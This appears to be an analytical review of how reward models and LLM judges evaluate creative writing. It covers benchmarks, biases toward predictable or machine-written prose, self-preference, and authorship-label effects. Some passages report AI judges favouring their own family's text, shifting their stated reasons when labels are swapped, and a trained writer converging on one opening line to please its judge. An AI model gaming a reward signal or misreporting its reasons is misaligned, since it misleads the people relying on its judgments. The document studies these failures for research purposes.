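On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories that answered the same prompt and labels the one with more votes as better. It has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from after that.

Votes depend on more than the story, so they dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story was newer, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. The longer story still won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

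These corrections mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on 395,000 pairs without the corrections for time and length reached only 65% accuracy. It reached 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs corrected for time but not for length, and it strongly preferred longer stories. The best models trained on the corrected pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge tested.

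Under the earlier model of fame, correcting for time helps, because a story that gets more votes in less time is more likely to have received them because of its quality. But the correction doesn't remove luck, since Reddit usually shows popular replies first. A few early votes can therefore bring a story more readers and more votes, as early downloads did for songs in Music Lab.

The votes also reflect a particular taste. In the 50 pairs that Fein and colleagues read, winners often had a twist or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. A rubric learned from these winners would probably reward a clever punchline, whereas one learned from the ten anthologized stories would probably reward an unexplained ending. A model could predict votes very well and still underrate a story like "Cathedral".

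A second test used stories that nobody had voted on. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their reward model to select the best and worst of each batch. At least ten people then compared each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time, while Claude did no better than chance. This is better evidence than the 78% figure, because these stories had no popularity for the model to predict. But the gap is small for stories ranked first and last out of 64. The reward model seems to have learned a little about what readers enjoy, and much of its success on the Reddit pairs may not carry over to other writing.

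A more accurate reward model isn't necessarily more useful for training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a larger judge that agreed with 79% of held-out LitBench votes, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. They then used the smaller judges to train models to write. One small judge agreed with 79.2% of the larger judge's verdicts partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but the larger judge gave higher ratings to the writer trained with the earlier version. Because people didn't do the rating, this doesn't show which stories they would prefer.

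In another of their runs, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated stage of training began with the same line. Comparing stories in pairs makes this hard to prevent, because when both stories share an opening line, it gives the judge no reason to prefer either one.

### Human stories as the winners

Another way to get labels is to assume that human stories are better than machine-written ones. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this in part of its benchmark, in which a model has to pick the best story from each of 1,133 sets of four. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o was the best existing evaluator, at 66.3%, and seven of the eight reward models tested scored below 33%. StoryReward, the paper's own model, reached 75.0%.

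These figures look lower than LitBench's partly because picking one story out of four is harder than picking one out of two. If the three rejected stories are equally likely to be chosen, 66.3% is equivalent to about 86% on pairs under the Bradley-Terry model extended to four options.

Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse on sets whose best story was by a person, and concluded that these models tend to favour machine-written stories. But according to an appendix to *StoryAlign*, in the 509 sets that include a human story, the researchers presumed it was the best of the four and asked annotators only to confirm this. They dropped another 91 sets because the annotators were unsure. The benchmark therefore has no set in which a machine-written story beats a human one, and a judge would lose points for correctly preferring a good machine-written story to a mediocre human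 one. The annotators confirmed most of the labels, so the bias is probably real, but this test may exaggerate it.

StoryReward was trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories, with one story in each pair labeled as preferred. In roughly 6,000 pairs, both stories came from the Chinese website Douban, and the preferred story was the one with more readers. In about 30,000, the preferred story was written by a human, and the other was the same story after a language model had deliberately damaged it, for instance by changing the ending. In another 10,000, two language models continued the same opening, and the preferred continuation came from the model that had seen how the human author continued it. Most of the remaining pairs were machine-written stories labeled by other language models.

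The researchers had first trained a model to prefer the human stories over machine-written continuations, and it scored below 30% on the benchmark. They suggest that it learned superficial differences between human and machine writing and ignored quality. This is plausible, but a model that only recognized human writing would have scored about 59%, by getting all 509 sets with a human story right and guessing on the rest. The researchers' model had probably learned something narrower, such as the habits of the particular writers and models in its training pairs.

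Other learned rubrics could fail in the same way. If the exemplars differ from the contrast set in some obvious way unrelated to quality, a model will probably learn that difference first, because doing so is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

StoryReward's own 75.0% could come partly from recognizing human writing or from matching the preferences of the language models that helped label the benchmark. A further test avoids the first problem because Llama 3.1 wrote all the stories, 16 for each of about 100 prompts. People ranked the stories, and each reward model picked one per prompt. StoryReward's pick ranked above that of each of five other reward models in 68% to 75% of cases and below it in 14% to 26%, so StoryReward must have learned more than how to tell human writing from machine writing.

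### Citations as a measure of scientific taste

In science, citations work much like votes. Tong and colleagues trained a language model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers, reason about them in writing, and predict which one had more citations. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training set contained 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. The two papers in each pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, and one had at least eight more citations than the other.

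The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%. The most accurate version of the model improved from 69.7% to 82.7% with training, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%. It did about as well on papers from 2025, all newer than its training papers. A version trained only on computer science also improved in physics and mathematics.

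A model could predict citations accurately by recognizing famous researchers or popular topics, so Tong and colleagues built two more sets of paired papers. In one, both papers in a pair were by the same computer scientist, in the same field and from the same quarter. In the other, the two papers had closely related subjects, according to a program that measures text similarity. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs, so the model had learned more than which people and topics attract citations.

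They also tested whether the model could predict other measures of success. On pairs of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it agreed with the reviewers' scores 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. This is probably the best evidence that it learned something about merit, because reviewers read the whole paper and usually score it before it has many citations. But the pairs were easy to judge, because they came only from the highest-rated and lowest-rated tenth of papers each year and excluded those on which reviewers disagreed most. The reviewers' scores may also reflect the fashions of their field.

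Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 86.3% on pairs labelled by how much attention papers received in the news and on social media. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that this measures attention, not scientific quality. A model that had learned only to predict which papers get noticed would also improve on this test.

The researchers do not separate merit from fashion, because they define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to collect, and they prompt the model to pick the paper with more citations. Matching papers by topic removes the advantage of a popular subject, but not of a popular method or an abstract that follows current habits. The newer papers don't help much, since the researchers counted their citations within 19 months of publication, and a fashion could easily last that long. A better test would use older pairs in which one paper led in citations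 at first and the other overtook it decades later. If the model picked the early leader, that would mean it had learned fashion.

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train another model to propose research ideas, with the same kind of tournament that Motwani and colleagues used for stories. Three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas to see whether they worked. Using an untrained judge as the reward gave 73.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on learning from citations.

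Language models may also be poor substitutes for researchers here. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers and three language models rate the same 2,000 research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores. The reward models trained on the researchers' ratings correctly predicted 77% and 80% of their respective researchers' preferences between ideas. When each was used to predict the other researcher's preferences, accuracy fell only to about 75%. The reward models trained on language models' ratings predicted the researchers' preferences correctly between 46% and 67% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, but their tastes were much closer to each other's than to those of the language models.

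Gu and colleagues also tried to keep persuasive wording from raising an idea's score by having another model rewrite each idea in neutral language before their system scores it. This makes sense for research ideas, which people can usually separate from their wording. It would be much less useful for fiction, because a neutral rewrite of "Girl" would remove most of what makes it good.

### Drafts and their revisions

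An editor's changes to a draft offer a cleaner comparison than votes or citations. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,282 paragraphs written by language models and then edited by trained writers, who made about eight changes to each. They trained their Writing Quality Reward Model on 1,000 of these pairs to recognize the edited version and to predict the quality scores of both versions.

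The draft and its revision share a subject, a plot and most of their sentences, so the reward model can't learn from them that some subjects are more prestigious than others. Nobody chose the paragraphs for their fame, and neither version had a reputation when the editor worked on it. In the model of fame, the two versions have equal visibility and differ only in the changes the editor thought would improve the paragraph.

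The reward model still depends on the taste of the editors, who were graduate students in creative writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe good writing as having fewer clichés, no "revealed subtext" and little ornate prose. The last two traits are close to two of the criteria from the ten anthologized stories, unexplained endings and plain prose. If writing programmes teach the style of the stories they assign, some of the canon's style could reach the reward model through the editors.

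The training pairs also all start from machine-written drafts, so the model may learn to recognize machine-written prose instead of quality. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on five sets of pairs and compared it with other systems, including Pangram, a commercial AI detector that doesn't try to judge quality, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. Their accuracies were:

| Pairs | Edit-trained model | AI detector | o3 |
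|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and AI text | 99.8% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Longer stories by people and AI | 80.6% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | 72.6% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Award-winning authors and students' imitations | 67.3% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers rated by the public | 51.0% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

The detector's perfect score in the first row means the human text was always the labelled winner, so this row is weak evidence about quality. Without this row, the averages fall to 67.9% for the edit-trained model, 56.2% for the detector and 63.5% for o3.

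The pairs of passages by award-winning authors and student imitators are the most useful for telling quality from resemblance. People wrote both passages, and the students deliberately copied the award winners' style, so neither AI detection nor a crude measure of style should help much. The edit-trained model's accuracy of 67.3% on 300 pairs is well above chance, but other versions of it, built on the much larger Llama 3.1, mostly scored below 50%, so learning from edits doesn't reliably produce this ability.

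Chakrabarty and colleagues also tested the model with nine professional writers. For each of 100 AI drafts, a program generated 20 edited versions. The writers ranked the original, a random edit and the edit that the model scored highest. The model's choice had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores differed by less than half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. All the candidates were machine-written, so the model was helping to find better prose rather than just detecting human authorship.

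A model trained on edits can't learn much about what editors leave alone. These editors worked on single paragraphs and mostly fixed sentences. An editor rarely changes a paragraph's premise, so the two versions in each pair have nearly the same premise, just as they have nearly the same topic. Comparing versions of the same paragraph keeps an author's fame from influencing the model, but it also prevents the model from learning why one plot is better than another. Xia and colleagues found that the edit-trained model scored only 24.0% on their sets of complete stories, no better than guessing.

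A later version of the model has less of this protection. Because the first version had not been trained on any excellent human writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labelled 10 out of 10, and 80 paragraphs that creative writing students had published in literary magazines, each labelled 7.5. The new version's median score for award-winning authors was 8.9, while its medians for various language models writing from short prompts were between 4.8 and 6.6. The researchers treat this as evidence that language models are far behind trained writers.

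They may well have been right about the models of the time, but these scores are weak support for it. Each paragraph received its ten because its author had won a prize, not because a reader had rated it, so the model was learning to give high scores to text that resembles prizewinners' prose. It did give high scores to authors who were not among the five, which shows that prizewinners have something recognizable in common, as the corpus studies had already found. That shared feature could be quality, literary style or the absence of habits typical of machine writing.

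### Pairs with equal correctness

General-purpose reward models can score about 95% on standard tests, but in many of those tests, factual mistakes or ignored instructions show which response is worse. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to remove such clues in *Beyond Correctness*. They had 20 language models respond to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and discarded responses with serious errors. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. The researchers kept 1,800 pairs in which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

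Four standard reward models, which output a score without explanation, averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%. One reward model that writes its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and that judging subjective quality may require written reasoning.

The first conclusion is reasonable, though the models' results vary widely around the average. One of the standard models was right on 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain. Another was designed to score mathematics. The published English results for two of the four models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

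The evidence that reasoning helps is much weaker. The 81.8% comes from a single model on English text, and the same model scored 73.3% in Chinese. Two other reward models that reason in writing scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, so the average for all three across both languages is about 65%. One of these two is the same size as the top-scoring model but scored 56.8% in English. Among the LLM judges, o3 reasons at length but scored 48.1% in English. The training method seems to matter more than whether a judge reasons. Fein and colleagues found that reasoning lowered their trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%, whereas Raychev and colleagues found that it helped when they trained the judges by reinforcement learning.

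The pairs also weren't closely matched in length. In English, the preferred texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. The 81.8% could therefore partly reflect a preference for longer texts. Ying and colleagues don't report how often choosing the longer text would have been correct.

The benchmark does help separate quality from resemblance to celebrated work in one way, because every text was new and machine-written. No author had a reputation, and no judge could succeed by recognizing human prose. But the annotators used a rubric that reserved the top score for writing fit for publication and gave a 2 to competent but predictable work. A judge with a typicality bias would lose points for preferring predictable texts, but one that had learned the style of published fiction might gain points.

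## Controlled tests of what LLM judges prefer

Because a judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons, the most useful tests change one feature of a text while keeping its quality the same. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for 12 kinds of bias, including a preference for length, confident wording, citations and attractive formatting. They took pairs of answers that people had already compared, added one irrelevant feature, and measured bias only on pairs the judge had originally got right. This keeps other errors, such as mistakes in arithmetic, from being counted as bias.

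The 12 include neither predictability nor resemblance to famous writing. Both are much harder to add to a text than a citation, so the evidence on them is less clear-cut.

### Judges and predictable text

The first evidence that LLM judges overrate predictable text came from a study of why they favor their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight language models judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer.

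The researchers had not told GPT-4 which answers were its own. They suspected that judges favour text they find easy to predict, which a model's own text usually is. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers, then compared how often judges and people chose the first one. Four of the six models whose perplexity they could measure favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, and so did several Llama models. For those four, the preference was about as strong whether or not the judge had written one of the answers.

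These models are old, and the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest preference for its own answers. They also sorted existing answers instead of changing them, so the predictable answers may have differed from the others in more than predictability. For example, longer answers often have lower perplexity, and judges of that period were known to overrate length.

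A judge can apparently also favour a familiar kind of text for reasons that perplexity doesn't capture. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) had judges choose between an English answer and one in another language, and most judges favoured English. For one multilingual judge, preferences correlated with the difference in perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. This judge leaned toward English even when the difference in perplexity was the same. The questions were factual, so the figures may not carry over to stories.

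### The same bias in people's ratings

Judges may have learned this preference from people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, proposed that the people who rate training data prefer typical text, and wrote the rating as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\epsilon$ is noise. The term $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, gives to the response. The weight $\alpha$ measures people's typicality bias and is zero if they have none.

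To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more predictable response was rated more helpful. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another. Taken literally, these estimates mean that people prefer a response about 60% of the time when it has half the perplexity of an equally correct one.

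That is a moderate bias, and part of it may reflect real differences in quality. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and clear writing is often easier to predict. The ratings were also of helpful answers, whereas readers of stories might enjoy some unpredictability.

Zhang and colleagues then worked out what happens to a model trained on such ratings. Among equally good responses, the ideal trained model follows

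$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ again means stronger optimization. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, then $\gamma$ is 2, and a story that the base model wrote three times as often as an equally good rival becomes nine times as common. Typicality works as a tiebreaker, so it matters most where many responses are about equally good, as in fiction.

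But the estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into this formula, because it comes from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. With $\beta$ at 0.1, using 0.57 directly would give an exponent of 6.7, but the equivalent exponent for a 300-token story is only about 1.02. The derivation therefore shows the direction of the bias's effect on a model in training, but not that the effect is strong. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also points out that a loss of variety is not inevitable, since some models end up more varied than the writing they learned from.

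### Stories rated by readers and by a judge

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, tested a judge on fiction. They took 100 human stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write another 100. Readers and a judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them. The judge rated each quality in a separate conversation, so that its score for one would not influence the next. Some of the average ratings were:

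| Quality | Readers, human stories | Readers, machine stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

Readers saw no significant difference in creativity, while the judge gave every machine story full marks for it. These scores are weak evidence for the strong bias toward machine writing that Tutone and colleagues describe, because the judge's gap of 0.10 is no larger than the readers' gap of 0.11. The judge's gap is statistically significant only because its scores hardly vary. The novelty and originality scores are better evidence, because the judge rated machine stories 0.70 points higher for novelty and 0.32 higher for originality, compared with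 0.15 and 0.05 for the readers.

The researchers call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories. Any bias the judge had was toward machine-written prose in general, or toward something that often comes with it, such as clean grammar. The human stories were by Reddit users, not celebrated authors, so the result is not evidence about whether the judge favors canonical style.

The judge's surprise ratings for the human stories were also almost unrelated to readers' ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). The correlation was 0.23 for creativity and 0.31 for elaboration, the highest of the 11 correlations. Each story had only about two readers, so their average ratings were noisy, which lowers all of these correlations. Noise alone probably doesn't explain a figure as low as 0.01, though readers may agree less about surprise than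 about how detailed a story is.

On all 11 qualities, including novelty and originality, the judge tended to give lower scores to stories that were harder for it to predict. This is odd, since novel writing ought to be harder to predict. But machine stories are usually more predictable and also got higher scores, so the correlation could simply reflect who wrote them. Among the human stories alone, less predictable ones still tended to score lower with both the judge and the readers. Among the machine stories, the relation was very weak and ran the other way. If the judge simply favored predictable text, the same pattern should have appeared in both groups, although so many machine stories got perfect scores that there was little room for it to appear among them.

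The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of authorship, because the human and machine stories answered different prompts and the machine stories had a limit of 500 words. Readers could choose English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many readers probably read them in machine translation, which could have hidden differences noticeable in the originals.

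The judge's creativity scores seem to reflect a different idea of creativity from the readers'. They were most closely related to its scores for elaboration and unrelated to its scores for surprise, whereas readers' creativity scores were related to novelty, originality and surprise. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar emphasis on the surface of a story when six models chose from a list of 200 story requirements. The models chose requirements about style 1.78 times as often as requirements about events, and asking for creativity didn't change how often they chose style. However, the models were planning stories, and they may not show the same preference when judging them.

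### Following judges through training

If training makes a model's writing more predictable, it might also make the model prefer predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on OLMo-2 and Zephyr, two families of 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. In both families, a base model is trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to favour the better of two answers (preference training). OLMo-2 has one further stage, on tasks with checkable answers.

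Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The stories became more predictable between each family's first and last stages. Their average perplexity, measured with the other family's base model, fell from about 6.8 to 5.9 for OLMo-2 and from about 8.2 to 5.0 for Zephyr.

Each copy then judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. Base models can't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers showed each judge two stories followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and measured how likely it was to continue with "A" or "B". They averaged over both orders and fitted

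$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, $s$ is a story's average surprise per token (the logarithm of its perplexity) and $\ell$ is its length. If $b$ is negative, the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is equal.

For OLMo-2, $b$ fell from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 in the final model, which raises the probability of choosing the more predictable story in a typical pair by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's $b$ rose from +0.024 to +0.076, a shift away from predictable stories, but this change disappeared when a different model measured predictability.

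Ten prompts are too few to rule out a modest increase in the preference for the more predictable story after training. The 95% upper limit on the increase was 2.7 points for a typical pair and about 5 points for the widest ones. The OLMo-2 base model's preference was about 2.5 points, so training could have doubled it without the study detecting the change. The upper limits may also be too low, because the method used to calculate them is unreliable with so few prompts.

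These results conflict less with those of Wataoka and colleagues and Tutone and colleagues than they might seem to. The experiment measured what training adds to a judge's preference, and a base model might already have one from learning to predict billions of sentences. The judges also never read stories by models from their own family. Much larger models, with more training on people's preferences, could change in ways that these two did not. But if ordinary training teaches judges to prefer predictable prose, we would expect a clearer effect than this.

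Training did change other habits. When the question was which story was more creative, judges in both families became more inclined to choose the longer one. When it was which was better, Zephyr's judges again leaned more toward long stories, but OLMo-2's leaned more toward short ones. Order mattered more too. When the researchers swapped the two stories, the OLMo-2 base model's probability of choosing a given story changed by 15 points on average, compared with 37 for the final model. For Zephyr, the change rose from 15 points to 21. (These figures are for the question about creativity.)

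### Judges that preferred scrambled words

Before trusting any of these preferences, Nik Khah and Bahreini checked that the judges could tell a story from nonsense. They paired 60 stories with copies of themselves in which the words were in random order. To pass, a judge had to prefer the real story at least 80% of the time. The results depended heavily on the question:

| Judge | Chose the real story as "more creative" | Chose the real story as "better" |
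|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 after fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2 after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2 final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr after fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after preference training | 40% | 98% |

Most of the trained judges that failed answered "A" whichever story came first, so they scored near 50%. The fine-tuned Zephyr model instead chose the scrambled words, an example of what Kant called original nonsense, 87% of the time. The researchers think it equated "creative" with "unusual", whether or not the text made sense.

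The prompt for the second column mistakenly read "The more better response", but the two fine-tuned judges also passed with correct grammar. This is why the slopes above come from the question about which story was better.

The same judges still made varied choices between real stories when asked about creativity, so the failure may matter less when every text is coherent. Larger judges may not fail at all. But a rubric item such as "originality" relies on the judge understanding the word as people do, and testing the judge on a scrambled copy is an easy way to check this. A judge that passes can still miss other flaws, since none of these judges reliably noticed when a story answered the wrong prompt, even when asked which story was better.

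### Why predictability is hard to isolate

Each pair in the main experiment also compared stories from two different training stages, so the more predictable story usually came from the more highly trained model. A judge might have been responding to either difference. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore tried to make pairs that differed only in predictability, with both stories written by the final version of Zephyr.

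The researchers first asked the model for stories it considered improbable. These were no less predictable than its ordinary stories, perhaps because it used familiar ideas like apocalypses and hidden rooms. They then raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often. This made the stories much less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, "hasn't existed for centuries". Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. These differences were smaller, and two of the four less predictable stories they read had serious breaks in logic.

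The two researchers read eight pairs of stories blind and preferred the more predictable story in six. They abandoned the experiment without showing the pairs to any LLM judge, because a judge that made the same choices might have been right.

Other evidence for typicality bias has the same problem. The readers recruited by Tutone and colleagues also rated less predictable human-written stories somewhat lower, so a judge that does the same is not necessarily biased. A fair test needs stories that are hard to predict but coherent, with quality ratings from people. Good human writers can supply such stories, which a small model can't write reliably.

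### What an author's name does

Labels are much easier to change than prose, because the text can stay exactly the same. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The share choosing GPT-4's version was:

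| Labels | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the judges' by 34.3. The researchers also give the effect as Cohen's $h$, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

The effect size was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for the LLM judges, and each of the 13 judges showed a larger effect than people did. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

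The judges seem to favour human authorship in general. The original labels named Queneau, but the effect was about as large when the labels read only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and when they compared "an award-winning AI" with "a human". Testing whether fame adds to the effect would require crediting the same passage to Queneau and to an unknown person. The closest evidence is from Rospocher (2026), who found that an author's publication record and institution affected LLM judges' scores for scientific papers.

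A second experiment had 14 models judge one another's versions as well as Queneau's. Swapping the labels moved their choices by 25.8 points, so the effect did not depend on GPT-4's writing. The judges also wrote short explanations, which often supported a different version after the swap. This happened in 30% of cases when a judge discussed how well the versions followed a formal rule, but in only 9% when it discussed clarity. The models wrote their explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not show how they chose.

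A precise rubric item is little use if the judge doesn't check it, and authorship labels swayed the LLM judges even on an exercise with a definite rule. The exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. In the first experiment, the LLM judges chose that version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% when it was credited to a human. People chose it 39% of the time with the correct label and 18% when it was credited to a human, though only about 30 people saw it under each label.

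Newer judges may be less sensitive to labels. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon score four of Popov's own nonfiction texts from 0 to 10 under filenames such as "Document_from_Sergey" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". Each judge scored each combination of text and filename 152 times. Compared with a human name or no name, an AI's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT and 0.20 for Gemini, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude. When Popov repeated the test on 90 texts by language models, all three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under AI names than under human ones.

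These effects are hard to compare with the 34-point shift, which looks far larger. A filename is a weaker hint than an explicit label, and a difference of a tenth of a point can decide a choice between two equally good texts. The averages also hide larger effects on particular texts. Claude scored one text 0.75 points higher with Claude's name on it than with a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. Checking only the average bias could therefore miss serious unfairness to individual writers.

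Popov also measured how judges scored writing by their own model family when the filename didn't identify the writer. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how well each model wrote, GPT scored its own family's texts 0.34 points too high and Gemini 0.55 too high, while Claude scored its own 0.28 too low. For GPT and Gemini, the prose itself affected scores more than the name in the filename did.

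Labels and prose can therefore bias a judge in opposite directions. A judge that overrates machine prose but marks down anything labelled as AI could look fair in a test with correct labels. Removing the labels would then make its scores less fair to human writers.

### Recognizing famous passages

The corpus studies found canonical novels less predictable than others, so canonical fiction could be a good source of stories that are hard to predict but coherent. But an LLM judge may have been trained on these novels, and removing the author's name from a passage does little good if the judge can still identify the author.

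Models can often identify the source of a literary excerpt. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3 8B named the right author for 33% of the excerpts in one literary dataset. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization because it assumes the base model was unlikely to know each author's style well enough to guess. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that very popular books were the most memorized, and that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized far more than the other models tested. Translating the excerpts may not prevent recognition, because *OWL* (2025) found that models could recall bestselling books in several languages.

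Models differ in how well they recognize famous books. When *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2024) removed characters' names from short passages of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Llama 3 could not fill in any of them. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4 got 42% right on the same kind of test. One judge can recognize a passage that another does not, so researchers would have to check each judge separately.

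Recognition could distort a test of canonical works in two ways. A judge that recognizes "The Lottery" was probably trained on a great deal of praise for it, and might repeat that praise instead of judging the prose. Memorization also lowers a text's perplexity, as it probably did for Du Fu's poems. If a judge had the typicality bias that Zhang and colleagues estimated for people, it would choose a memorized passage with a perplexity of 2 over an equally good new one with a perplexity of 15 about 76% of the time. This would look like a preference for the canon, but the same judge might give a low score to a new story in the same style.

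None of these papers tested whether recognizing a passage changes its score. The Queneau experiment hints that recognition may not matter much. *Exercises in Style* is well known, and some of the 13 judges had probably seen it in training, but without labels they chose Queneau's versions only about half the time. However, the judges were asked about matching a style, and they might give more weight to reputation when asked which text is better. Recognition could also explain part of o3's success at telling award-winning authors from their student imitators.

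A direct test would use passages from the same book, only some of which the judge can complete from memory. Readers who don't know the book would also rate them all. If the judge rated only the memorized passages higher than the readers did, recognition would be the likely cause.

Even that would not show whether judges favour canonical style. There is reasonable but uneven evidence that they favour machine-typical prose, from judges that overrated predictable answers, machine-written stories or texts from their own model family. In the label experiments, judges favoured texts labelled as the work of human authors, famous or not. To test for a preference for canonical style, researchers would need new writing in that style that no judge can have memorized, such as a fresh imitation of "Girl".

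## Blind reader comparisons of imitation and quality

Readers have already judged fresh imitations of celebrated authors, though not of "Girl". Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked two separate questions about pairs of passages: which one is closer to the author's style, and which one is better written. If readers treated resemblance as quality, the two questions would get much the same answers. (Chakrabarty also worked on the edit-trained reward model.)

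### Imitating fifty authors

Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors, 34 of whom had won a major prize. The list includes Virginia Woolf and Sally Rooney, as well as Flannery O'Connor and Shirley Jackson, who each wrote one of the ten most anthologized stories. For each author, the imitators received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. They had to write up to 450 words in the author's style, covering the events in the summary.

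The human imitators were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. They chose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far behind current models, were given the same prompt.

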